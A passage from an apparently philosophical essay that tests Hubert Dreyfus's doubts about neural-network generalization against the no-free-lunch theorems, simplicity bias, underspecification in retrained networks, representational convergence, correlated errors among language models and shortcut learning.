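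Peter Gärdenfors, in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), kept the maps but used many of them, one for colour, another for shape and so on, and let the context determine which ones count. He proposed that a natural property is a convex region of a map, one that contains everything lying between any two of its members. This excludes grue if the map has colour along one side and date of first examination along the other. A turquoise emerald first examined in 2030 lies halfway between a green one from 2029 and a blue one from 2031, and those two are grue but the turquoise one is not. However, this result depends on having already chosen that map, because someone who drew it with grue and bleen in place of the colours would find that grue is convex and green is not.

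These models refute Goodman's suggestion that similarity is too slippery for serious use, because something that varies with context can still be definite in each context. Goodman compared similarity to motion, which makes sense once we specify a frame of reference. But he thought similarity was worse off, because once we name the property that two things share, calling them similar adds nothing. That is true of properties that a thing either has or lacks, but two shades of turquoise just on either side of the border between green and blue are very similar even though one is a green and the other a blue.

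The models do not specify where the weights should come from. Psychologists choose the features or maps and adjust the weights to fit what people say. In 1992 Dreyfus and Dreyfus raised this difficulty against the idea that experts store tens of thousands of past cases and look up the most similar one, because it leaves open how to measure similarity. Following Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus later held that we see a garbled input as a poor version of a typical one, without first comparing it with things we remember. But a smudged letter could be a poor version of several typical letters, and something has to make one of them the closest.

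### Human interests and the structure of the world

Some philosophers deny that all respects count equally toward similarity. Blue is more like yellow than like purple in countless contrived respects, such as being either blue or yellow, but it is closer to purple in a genuine respect. If they are right, plums and lawnmowers are similar in endless respects only because we count contrived ones.

A respect in which things are similar can be called genuine because it matters to people or because it reflects how the world is organized. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) uses the second standard, defining a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of nature and not human interests. Quine described a gradual movement from our animal sense of similarity towards a scientific one that meets this second standard.

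The two standards give different results for gemstones. Ruby and blue sapphire are the same mineral, a form of aluminium oxide, and differ in colour because of traces of other elements. Red spinel is a different mineral, which also contains magnesium. A learner told to fetch another stone like the ruby would be right to bring the sapphire if chemical structure matters, and the spinel if the aim is a red jewel. For centuries jewellers classed red spinels with rubies, and the Black Prince's Ruby in the British Imperial State Crown is a spinel.

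Dreyfus tends not to separate these standards. He required a network to judge similarity as humans do, but he also traced human judgments of similarity partly to the way a body interacts with the structure of the world. In the tank story, sunny and cloudy days do differ, so the network found a real regularity and failed only because it was not the one the army wanted. Evidence that networks converge on the world's structure would therefore answer Dreyfus only where people care about that structure. But if Quine was right, our sense of similarity often follows real regularities, and a network might learn many of those from data without having a human body.

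Dreyfus is right that similarity alone does not determine how a learner should generalize from its examples. Some similarities have to count for more than others, and the learner cannot get all of that ranking from the examples. This is equally true of people, bees and networks, and it does not imply that a network's ranking must differ from ours. Two people usually agree on what is alike even though the possible similarities are endless, so the number of possible similarities doesn't show how much two learners will differ. We can find that out only by comparing what they treat as alike, for instance by asking both to pick the odd one out of three objects.

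## Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

Computer scientists also concluded that training examples cannot fully determine how a learner ranks possible rules, and they called whatever else determines the ranking *bias*. Tom Mitchell defined it in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ..." (the training examples). Gordon and desJardins quote this definition in a survey of ways to select a bias. Researchers now usually write *inductive bias* to avoid confusion with prejudice and with a statistical meaning of "bias".

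The definition includes biases that nobody intended or can describe. A programmer gives a program an inductive bias by making it try straight lines before curves, and also by choosing a convolutional network just because it was already installed.

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which describe what happens when there is no reason to prefer one bias over another. Wolpert credited the name to the computer scientist David Haussler. The theorems partly prove Dreyfus's point that examples do not determine the type.

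### The theorem and the tanks

Take a finite set of possible inputs, each with a correct answer of yes or no. A labelling gives the correct answer for every input. A learner is any fixed procedure that takes some inputs with their correct answers and returns a rule for all of them. Its error on unseen cases is the share of the remaining inputs that its rule gets wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, state the simplest version of the theorem. For every learner, and every training set that leaves out at least one input,

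average error on unseen cases, over all labellings = 1/2

where the average counts each labelling equally.

The tank story is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that a picture has only two features, whether it contains a tank and whether the day was sunny. The training pictures show tanks in sunshine, labelled yes, and empty forest under cloud, labelled no. That leaves two unseen kinds of picture, which can be labelled in four ways:

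| Picture | Seen in training | "Tank" | "Sun" | "Either" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sunny | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No tank, cloudy | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Tank, cloudy | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| No tank, sunny | no | no | yes | yes | no |

A learner that settles on "tank" labels both unseen pictures correctly if "tank" is the correct labelling, gets both wrong if "sun" is correct, and gets one wrong if "either" or "both" is correct. Its error rates are 0, 1, ½ and ½, which average ½. Learners that settle on "sun", "either" or "both" have the same four error rates in a different order, so they also average ½. The full theorem also averages over the labels of the training pictures, which gives sixteen labellings in all, but the same calculation applies whatever those labels are.

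More generally, for any unseen input, half of the labellings that fit the training examples give it one label and half give it the other, because changing only that input's label turns one such labelling into another that also fits. Whatever the learner answers is therefore wrong in half of them.

The result holds for sensible and silly learners alike. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone predicting each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on previous mornings. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. So expecting tomorrow to be like today does no better, on this count, than expecting the opposite.

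Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. One of his examples was cross-validation, in which an engineer tests several algorithms on data held back from training and keeps the one that does best. By his reasoning, this has no more formal justification than keeping the one that does worst.

### What the average assumes

Wolpert's conclusion depends on counting every labelling equally. A hundred photographs can be labelled yes or no in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, about 10³⁰, and nearly all of these labellings look as if someone had tossed a coin for each photograph. If coin tosses did decide the labels, the hundredth photograph of a tank would be as likely to be labelled no as yes, even after ninety-nine tanks had been labelled yes, so all learners would do equally well. Rao and colleagues made this objection in 1995, describing the assumption as "a uniformly random universe,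 in which learning is impossible".

Wolpert replied that anyone who favours one learner must first show that the world suits it. His claim was that nobody can prove one learner better than another without assuming something about the world, not that learners perform equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because the claim that all learners are equivalent also needs an assumption about how probable each labelling is, and Wolpert gave no good reason for treating all labellings as equally probable. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to learning problems.

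A weaker result, which involves no averaging, is that every learner does badly on some problem that another learner does well on. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) quotes a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam for sequences of 0s and 1s. It starts with any program that predicts the next digit from the earlier ones, and builds a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program gets every digit of this sequence wrong. But the sequence follows a definite rule, and a second program that runs the first and reverses its predictions gets every digit right.

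Belot also compares how many infinite sequences a method can and cannot learn, where learning a sequence means predicting every digit correctly from some point on. Any method learns only countably many sequences, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on uncountably many.

### How much of this helps Dreyfus

The weaker result is enough to establish Dreyfus's third premise, that something besides the examples determines which type a network uses. It also rules out answering his argument with a learner so general that it has no bias, or with one whose bias suits every problem that some learner could solve.

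Neither result gives any advantage to human biases. If people's conclusions depend in some fixed way on their brains and experience, then people are learners in the theorem's sense, and they too are wrong about half the unseen cases, averaged over all labellings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald allow that everyday human reasoning may involve informal factors that no fixed procedure captures. Dreyfus might have welcomed that exception, but it would mean only that the theorem does not apply to people.

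A learner needs a bias that suits the problems it will face. For Dreyfus these are the problems of human life, so the correct column in the table is "tank". Any learner that ends up in that column will do, whether an engineer told it to ignore brightness or it learned from earlier pictures that brightness tends not to matter. The theorem puts no condition on where a bias comes from, so it does not show that someone has to design it by hand.

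### Justification relative to a model

Dreyfus worried that a network's ability to generalize would come entirely from its designer's choices. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that, for many standard learning methods, relying on such choices is not a flaw. These methods take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which is a set of rules to choose from. The user must supply the model, which carries most of the bias. One can therefore ask whether a method makes good use of the model it is given, but it is unreasonable to ask whether it works in every possible world.

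Often it provably does. The most basic method picks whichever rule in the model makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If the model contains N rules and there are n examples, all drawn independently from one source, the chosen rule's expected error on new cases from that source exceeds the best rule's error by at most

√(ln N / 2n)

With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, the bound is about 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points. With a million rules it is only 8.3 points, because it depends on the logarithm of N. By the same mathematics, a method that picked the rule with the most mistakes would end up close to the worst rule in the model. So relative to a model, sensible methods have a justification that silly ones lack.

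This answers Wolpert better than it answers Dreyfus. Suppose the model consists of the four rules in the table, which all fit the training pictures perfectly. The guarantee holds only for new pictures from the same source, so it does not apply to tanks under cloud. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that the choice of model still needs its own justification.

They also single out deep learning as a harder case. Someone who fits a straight line has explicitly assumed that the rule is linear. A large network can compute very many different functions, and its architecture, starting weights and training procedure together bias it toward one of them. Nobody wrote that bias down, so it is hard to say what assumption one would have to justify.

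### A bias towards simplicity

The unwritten bias may be a preference for simple rules. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that neural networks have this preference and that it suits most real problems, however different they look.

Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given piece of data. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. There are few short programs, so at most one string in 512 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string, and at most one in about half a million has one at least 20 bits shorter.

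The no-free-lunch average therefore consists almost entirely of labellings with no pattern that a short program could capture. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to show that real labels are different. If a network gives probability p to the correct label, a standard coding scheme can store that label in about −log₂ p bits. At p = 0.99 this is 0.0145 bits, so 100,000 yes-or-no labels would take about 1,450 bits, compared with 100,000 for a plain list. The total must also include a program that describes the network, but with enough labels it is still shorter than the plain list. They compressed the labels of most of the tables of data they tried and of two standard collections of small photographs, which would almost never be possible if the labels had been assigned by coin toss.

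Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether an architecture whose bias suits one kind of data can also learn from another. They took tables from fields such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, and turned each row into a small image in which each pixel held the value of one column. They trained convolutional networks on these images. Such networks suit pictures because they treat neighbouring pixels as related, but neighbouring columns of a table need not be related. The networks still performed well, and the team could explain almost all of their success by the simplicity of the rules the networks had learned.

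The explanation rests on a relative of the earlier formula. If a rule takes K bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new cases from the same source is at most

training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 5.9 percentage points. The formula does not include the number of rules the network could have learned. For the tables, the bound came close to the error the team measured.

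This is good evidence against Dreyfus's claim that a designer's restrictions equip a network for only one context, but it applies to architectures rather than individual trained networks. The researchers trained a new network for every table and tested it on rows from the same table, so no network had to apply what it had learned in one setting to another.

In experiments, GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + i) × i. The probability fell roughly exponentially as the shortest formula grew longer, and the largest version of the model had a stronger preference for simple sequences than the smallest. But GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text, and this preference may have come from that training.

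Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights many times, without training it, and had each version produce a sequence of ten symbols of two kinds. Repetitive sequences, such as the same symbol ten times or two symbols in alternation, came up exponentially more often than irregular ones. Trained GPT-2 favoured them even more strongly. This counts against Dreyfus's view that an unrestricted network generalizes arbitrarily, because the untrained model favoured repetitive sequences even though nobody had restricted it to them.

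### Preferences that exclude nothing

Dreyfus argued that a designer must choose between a restricted network that cannot adapt and an unrestricted one that generalizes arbitrarily. He gave no example of a modeller who had built the restricted kind. The statistical paper he cited is *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat.

The bias in that title is the statistical kind. If you fit the same type of curve to many different samples of data, bias is how far the average curve lies from the truth, and variance is how much the curves differ from one another. Straight lines fitted to curved data miss in the same way every time, so they have high bias and low variance. Very flexible curves follow the random variation in each sample, so they have high variance. If lowering one always raised the other, a designer would have to choose between a network with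 high bias and one with high variance.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that one has to choose. He contrasts restrictions, which remove rules from the hypothesis space, with *soft inductive biases*, which leave every rule in but favour some over others. His main example is a polynomial, a formula of the kind w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, with many terms. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

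misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1

The sum is a penalty on the coefficients wⱼ, and it grows steeply for higher powers of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the learner will use little more than the first two terms. If they follow a complicated curve, the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty, and the learner uses the higher terms too. Wilson fitted three kinds of polynomial to various amounts of simple and complicated data. The first went up to the power 2, the second up to 15, and the third up to 15 with the penalty. The penalized polynomial did at least as well as the others in every case.

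Engineers can soften the assumptions in an architecture in the same way. Rotating a molecule doesn't change what it is, so it makes sense to build a network whose answers cannot change with rotation. Wilson reports that Finzi and colleagues (2021) instead built a network that favours such answers without requiring them. It did about as well as the restricted network on molecules, and much better on data where the symmetry held only roughly or not at all. A network with a soft bias can therefore still be useful where the designer's assumption is wrong. For instance, a network with a soft bias towards ignoring position could learn from examples to tell a ball on the left from a ball on the right.

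Wilson argues that larger networks often prefer simple rules more strongly than smaller ones do, even though they can compute more functions. As a network grows, simple solutions make up a larger share of the weight settings that fit the data, so training is more likely to land on one. He regards the full explanation as an open question.

Soft biases defeat the dilemma as Dreyfus stated it, because they let a designer guide a network without fixing in advance what it may learn. They help less with the tank network. Training overrides a soft bias only when examples conflict with it, and every picture in that training set fits both "sun" and "tank". Even a mild preference for one rule therefore determines which one the network learns, just as a ban on the other would.

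More of the same data would not help either. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if an engineer used 20,000 held-back examples to choose among 100 million models, the winner's error on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those 20,000. This makes it possible to automate much of the designer's job. But if the held-back pictures come from the same two days as the training pictures, a model that detects sunshine will score as well as a model that detects tanks.

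### Simple in which language?

Whether a preference for simplicity favours the tank or the sunshine depends on how one measures simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity is relative to a programming language. In a language whose basic operations work on pixels, a test for sunshine is very short, because it only has to add up the brightness values and compare the total with a fixed number. A test for tanks would be far longer. In a language with a built-in command for finding vehicles, the tank test might be shorter. Goodman's "grue" raised the same difficulty.

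Defenders of simplicity reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. A program written in one language will run in another with a translator added, and the translator's length doesn't grow with the data. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that the language matters for short sequences. For any short sequence and any continuation, someone could choose a language that makes that continuation the most probable. As the sequence grows, predictions come to agree whatever the language. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore suggest putting everything one already knows before the new data, so that the sequence is never short.

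The series 1, 2, 4 shows how much a learner's predictions can depend on the language in which it expresses rules. A learner that considers polynomials with any number of terms, and picks the one of lowest degree that fits, predicts 7. When the next term turns out to be 8, it fits a new polynomial and predicts 15, and after 16 it predicts 31. It can fit any finite series, so it has ruled nothing out, yet if the series keeps doubling, each of its predictions will be too low by exactly 1. A learner whose language includes "multiply the last term by a fixed number" predicts 8, 16 and 32 correctly. Both learners prefer simple rules, but most people would say that only the second has understood the series.

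The polynomial learner at least receives a correction after every term, but the tank network's examples never correct its error, so the argument from accumulating data does not apply to it. Rathmanner and Hutter's advice to include earlier knowledge is more promising, because pictures from elsewhere might show tanks in all kinds of weather.

Goldblum and colleagues set this problem aside. Their argument is about problems that a learner cannot learn, which they distinguish from unusual test cases on which a trained model fails. They also note that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot implement some short programs that would generalize well. Such a network may learn a rule that is simple for it to represent but wrong outside its training data, and experiments have produced cases in which a preference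 for simple rules leads networks to learn shortcuts.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus expected networks trained on the same cases to give completely different answers to new ones. A shared preference for simple rules would make that less likely, but it could also lead many networks to rely on the same wrong similarity, such as sunshine in the photographs instead of tanks.

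## Whether networks trained on the same data generalize alike

The Dreyfus brothers expected networks trained on the same cases to disagree about new ones. They argued in 1992 that if no two networks generalize similarly, there is little reason to trust what a particular one does with a new case. They added that the few success stories of the time came from researchers who had trained many networks and publicized the one that did best on some additional test cases.

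Dreyfus also thought that such networks would differ internally. His evidence was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. It received seven characters at a time and had to pronounce the middle one. Its trainers started each trial from different random weights. By Dreyfus's account, a careful analysis of the hidden units found no features consistent across the trials, even when the network pronounced the text correctly.

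Networks that differ internally can still give the same answers. For example, two networks could encode letters differently and still pronounce every new word the same way. The argument about trust depends on the answers, which are also easier to compare than the internal encodings.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem, which it called *underspecification*. Training is underspecified when it could produce any of several models that do equally well on new data from the training source but behave differently on other data.

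One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. In this model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. At first, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, 30% of the population has the disease in the first version and less than 5% in the second. The starting values given to a fitting program determine which version it arrives at.

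D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified training, where retrained copies of a network can have different faults, from training where a network scores best by learning the wrong rule. In an example of the second kind, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the doctors' judgement, so any network with the best possible score would have used them, and every retrained copy would have had the same fault.

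To find out how much copies differ, the team trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Only the random seed differed, which determines such things as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% correct on the ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score did not clearly predict its score on the pixelated pictures, so picking the copy with the best test score, as the researchers in the brothers' account did, would not reliably have found the best one for pixelated pictures.

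The team also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. It compared the ResNet copies with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. All the BiT copies started from the same weights, pretrained on about 300 million pictures.

| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Correct on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Two copies disagree, ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object | 24.5% | 9.4% |
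| Two copies disagree, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Two ResNet copies disagreed about half the ObjectNet pictures, which is a large difference but not the "differing completely" that the Dreyfus brothers had written of. The copies gave the same label to 49.1% of the pictures, and both can have been right about at most 25.9%, so they gave the same *wrong* label to at least 23%. Independent mistakes would very rarely coincide when there are more than a hundred labels to choose from.

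### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a much wider spread in a test of language. They took 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Every copy was trained on MNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

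On new pairs from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs.

The team then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words, which is wrong when the subject and object swap places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have given 50%.

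The hundred copies adopted different rules for some constructions, but nearly all adopted the same wrong rule for others. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, but no copy got more than 4% of such passive sentences right.

Small test sets can exaggerate the differences between copies. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of fine-tuning each of two sizes of BERT to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but most of that came from the particular sentences in the test set. The estimated standard deviation for sentences of that kind in general was only 0.21 points. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its copies did differ in quality.

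*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same hundred copies. Those that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences and those that failed on them lie in separate "basins", regions of possible weight settings where the training error is low. The error is higher between the basins, which suggests that the differences in HANS results reflect two distinct solutions rather than better and worse versions of one.

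### Whether a shared start is enough

As a remedy, the brothers had proposed the kind of shared early training that human experts have. The hundred copies of BERT began with identical pretrained weights, a closer starting point than any two people have. They still diverged, so a shared start is not enough to make networks generalize alike.

But Dreyfus and Dreyfus meant lessons about the domain, such as a chess beginner's first rules. BERT's pretraining consisted largely of filling in missing words. The copies were taught what it means for one sentence to imply another only during fine-tuning, which is when they diverged. A fairer test would first train the copies on explicit lessons about subjects, objects and passives.

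The BiT copies also shared their pretraining, and they disagreed only half as often as the ResNet copies. But BiT was larger and was trained on far more images, so the shared pretraining may not be why its copies disagreed less. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS test with versions of BERT that differed in their pretraining seed, and found that this seed affected the results too.

McCoy and colleagues contrast their copies with children, who hear very different sentences and still arrive at similar grammars. They suggest giving models stronger inductive biases or training them on data that covers more constructions. The broader data would add examples on which the competing rules disagree.

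### Features that networks share

Dreyfus's report about NETtalk does not hold for networks in general. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) collects many cases in which separately trained networks developed similar features. One way to detect this similarity is to stitch two networks together, feeding the output of one network's early layers through a simple trained connection into the later layers of the other. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) showed that such a hybrid could perform well even when one network had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places. Dravid and colleagues (2023) found individual units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision networks, and named them Rosetta neurons.

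Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data and goals they are trained with. They named the idea after Plato, who held that an ideal reality lies behind what we perceive. To measure convergence, they compare which items two networks treat as close together:

1. Give both networks the same set of items and record each network's representation of every item as a list of numbers.
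2. For each item, find the ten others with the most similar representations in the first network, and do the same for the second.
3. Count how many of the ten appear on both lists, divide by ten, and average over all the items.

A score of 1 means the two networks always pick the same neighbours. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. The team also compared vision networks with language models, giving the vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16. With 1,024 pictures, chance would give about 0.01.

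"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" mainly explains the similarity between networks by arguing that few representations serve many tasks well, so broadly trained networks have less room to differ. The paper allows that a network built for one narrow task may do best with a shortcut of its own. NETtalk had one narrow task, so Dreyfus's report about it is compatible with the hypothesis.

They also calculated what the shared representation would be in a simplified world where every observation corresponds to exactly one event. A network that learns which observations tend to occur together would, up to a constant, give a and b the similarity

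log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Suppose forks and plates each appear in 1% of scenes. By chance they would appear together in 0.01% of scenes. If they appear together in 0.5%, the ratio inside the brackets is 50, and the network treats them as very similar. Someone laying a table would agree, but someone looking for something with prongs would consider the fork more similar to a garden rake. So even if networks converged perfectly on this measure, they would share only one of the kinds of similarity that people use.

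### How much convergence survives correction

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks tend to represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists produce more accidental resemblance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by accident.

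To correct the score, they shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, recompute the score many times, and count only the part of the original score that exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores. This correction lowered the correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall structure, but left it near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, though not on the distances between them.

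Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 pictures are too few. If a collection contains only two cars, any good network will treat them as neighbours. With thousands of cars, a vision network may match a car to one in the same pose, while a language model may match it to one of the same make. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among recent language models, better results on reasoning tests also no longer went with greater agreement with vision networks.

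Scores fell much less for networks that work with the same kind of data. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The evidence that networks trained on similar data share structure is therefore strong, and it contradicts the brothers' view that networks have little in common beyond their training cases.

It is less clear what the shared structure represents. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what networks are converging to, and that a measured match depends on the test data as well as the networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two networks represent the same thing. In the tank story, for example, a sunshine detector and a tank detector would match perfectly on the original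 photographs.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

When two networks give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of questions on which they disagree. Agreement does not limit their error rates, since two networks that always agree could both be wrong every time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistake. In one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even after the team controlled for whether models shared a company or architecture.

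Some of this agreement may not reflect a shared flaw in the models. If the answer key contains an error, good models will agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong, and people can also choose a tempting wrong option. Comparing models with people is therefore more informative than comparing them with random choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

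The Dreyfus brothers expected experts to agree and networks to disagree, and these models come close to reversing that. The brothers' argument for distrusting networks no longer applies in its original form, but shared mistakes are a different reason for caution, because they make a second model a poor check on the first. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overrated those less accurate than itself, since it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

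## Shortcut learning

Separately trained networks make the same mistakes partly because the same easy rule works for all of them during training. When that rule is not the intended one, researchers call it a shortcut. An example is the location rule in the star-and-moon experiment, which Geirhos and colleagues designed to show how shortcuts differ from other faults of learning.

### Four levels of rule

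They sort the rules that a network might follow into four levels, each of which contains the next:

1. *All possible rules.* Most are useless. "Answer 'star' if the picture contains a white pixel" fails even in training, because every moon contains white pixels too.
2. *Rules that fit the training pictures.* Storing the 4,000 pictures one by one would be enough.
3. *Rules that also work on new pictures from the same source.* The location rule does.
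4. *Rules that also work as intended on pictures from other sources.* The shape rule does.

A network has overfitted if its rule is at level 2 but not level 3, and it has learned a shortcut if its rule is at level 3 but not level 4.

A shortcut also differs from a response to noise, because its cue is correlated with the answer in the source of the training data. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network that detects grass is usually right about cows until someone shows it a cow on a beach. Noise, such as speckle from a camera sensor, has nothing to do with the answer, so a rule based on it stops working as soon as new pictures arrive.

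Only the fourth level refers to what people want, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule depends on who is judging. They describe the typical error as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction", which means that the network still generalizes. Networks trained on photographs, for instance, will confidently label some abstract patterns as guitars. The Dreyfus brothers had made almost the same point when they wrote that a network with a surprising answer may just have been using another type of generalization.

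### Why training favours easy cues

Once a network has learned one cue that gives nearly all the right answers, its training error is close to zero, and further training does little to make it learn a second. So it matters a great deal which cue the network learns first.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with pictures that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of a vehicle in the bottom half. Every picture in one class paired a 0 with a car, and every picture in the other paired a 1 with a truck. A network trained only on the vehicles got 95.4% right, but four kinds of network trained on the whole pictures used only the digits. Their accuracy fell to chance when the team shuffled the digits between pictures, and didn't change when it shuffled the vehicles.

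The digits predicted the class perfectly, but in a second experiment the easy cue was less accurate than the harder ones. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. One number predicted the class correctly 95% of the time, using a single threshold. Each of the others predicted it correctly every time, but required six thresholds because the two classes alternated in seven bands along its range. Networks trained without the easy number scored 100%. Networks trained with it relied on it alone and scored about 95%, and an extensive search over training settings did not fix this.

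Shah and colleagues call this an extreme simplicity bias. It complicates Goldblum and colleagues' case for simplicity, because here a preference for simple rules made the networks worse even on new examples from the same source. The data were artificial, however. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such experiments use partly made-up data because researchers have no general definition of a feature. A photograph of a cow in a field doesn't divide neatly into two cues the way an image of a digit joined to a truck does.

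Cues can be easy to use for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated examples from two hidden numbers, multiplied each by a chosen strength, and mixed them into a list of 100 numbers for the network. The intended number indicated the right class 90% of the time. When the other number was equally reliable but stronger, the networks relied on it more. When it was right only 85% of the time but 64 times as strong, the networks still relied on it more than the statistically best rule would.

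For a network with one hidden layer, and with some simplifying assumptions, Hermann and colleagues worked out when the less reliable cue wins. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut s than to the intended cue c if

aₛμₛ > a꜀μ꜀

where a is a cue's strength and μ measures its predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this formula, the worse cue wins once it is about 1.24 times as strong as the better one.

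In images, a feature's size can have the same effect as its strength. The team trained a network on images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class. The network relied on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide. This may be why networks so easily learn to rely on the grass in a picture instead of the cow. In a set of bird photographs, networks did better on birds against unusual backgrounds when the researchers had shrunk the background or removed its colour.

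A model can rely on a shortcut even when the intended cue is perfect and the shortcut is not. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in a very simple case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each of their examples was a list of 300 numbers. The second number was the correct answer, +1 or −1. The first was +10 or −10 and had the correct sign in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 were random. Their model, which only multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results, got all 1,000 training examples right, but fewer than 40% in a test set where the first number usually had the wrong sign.

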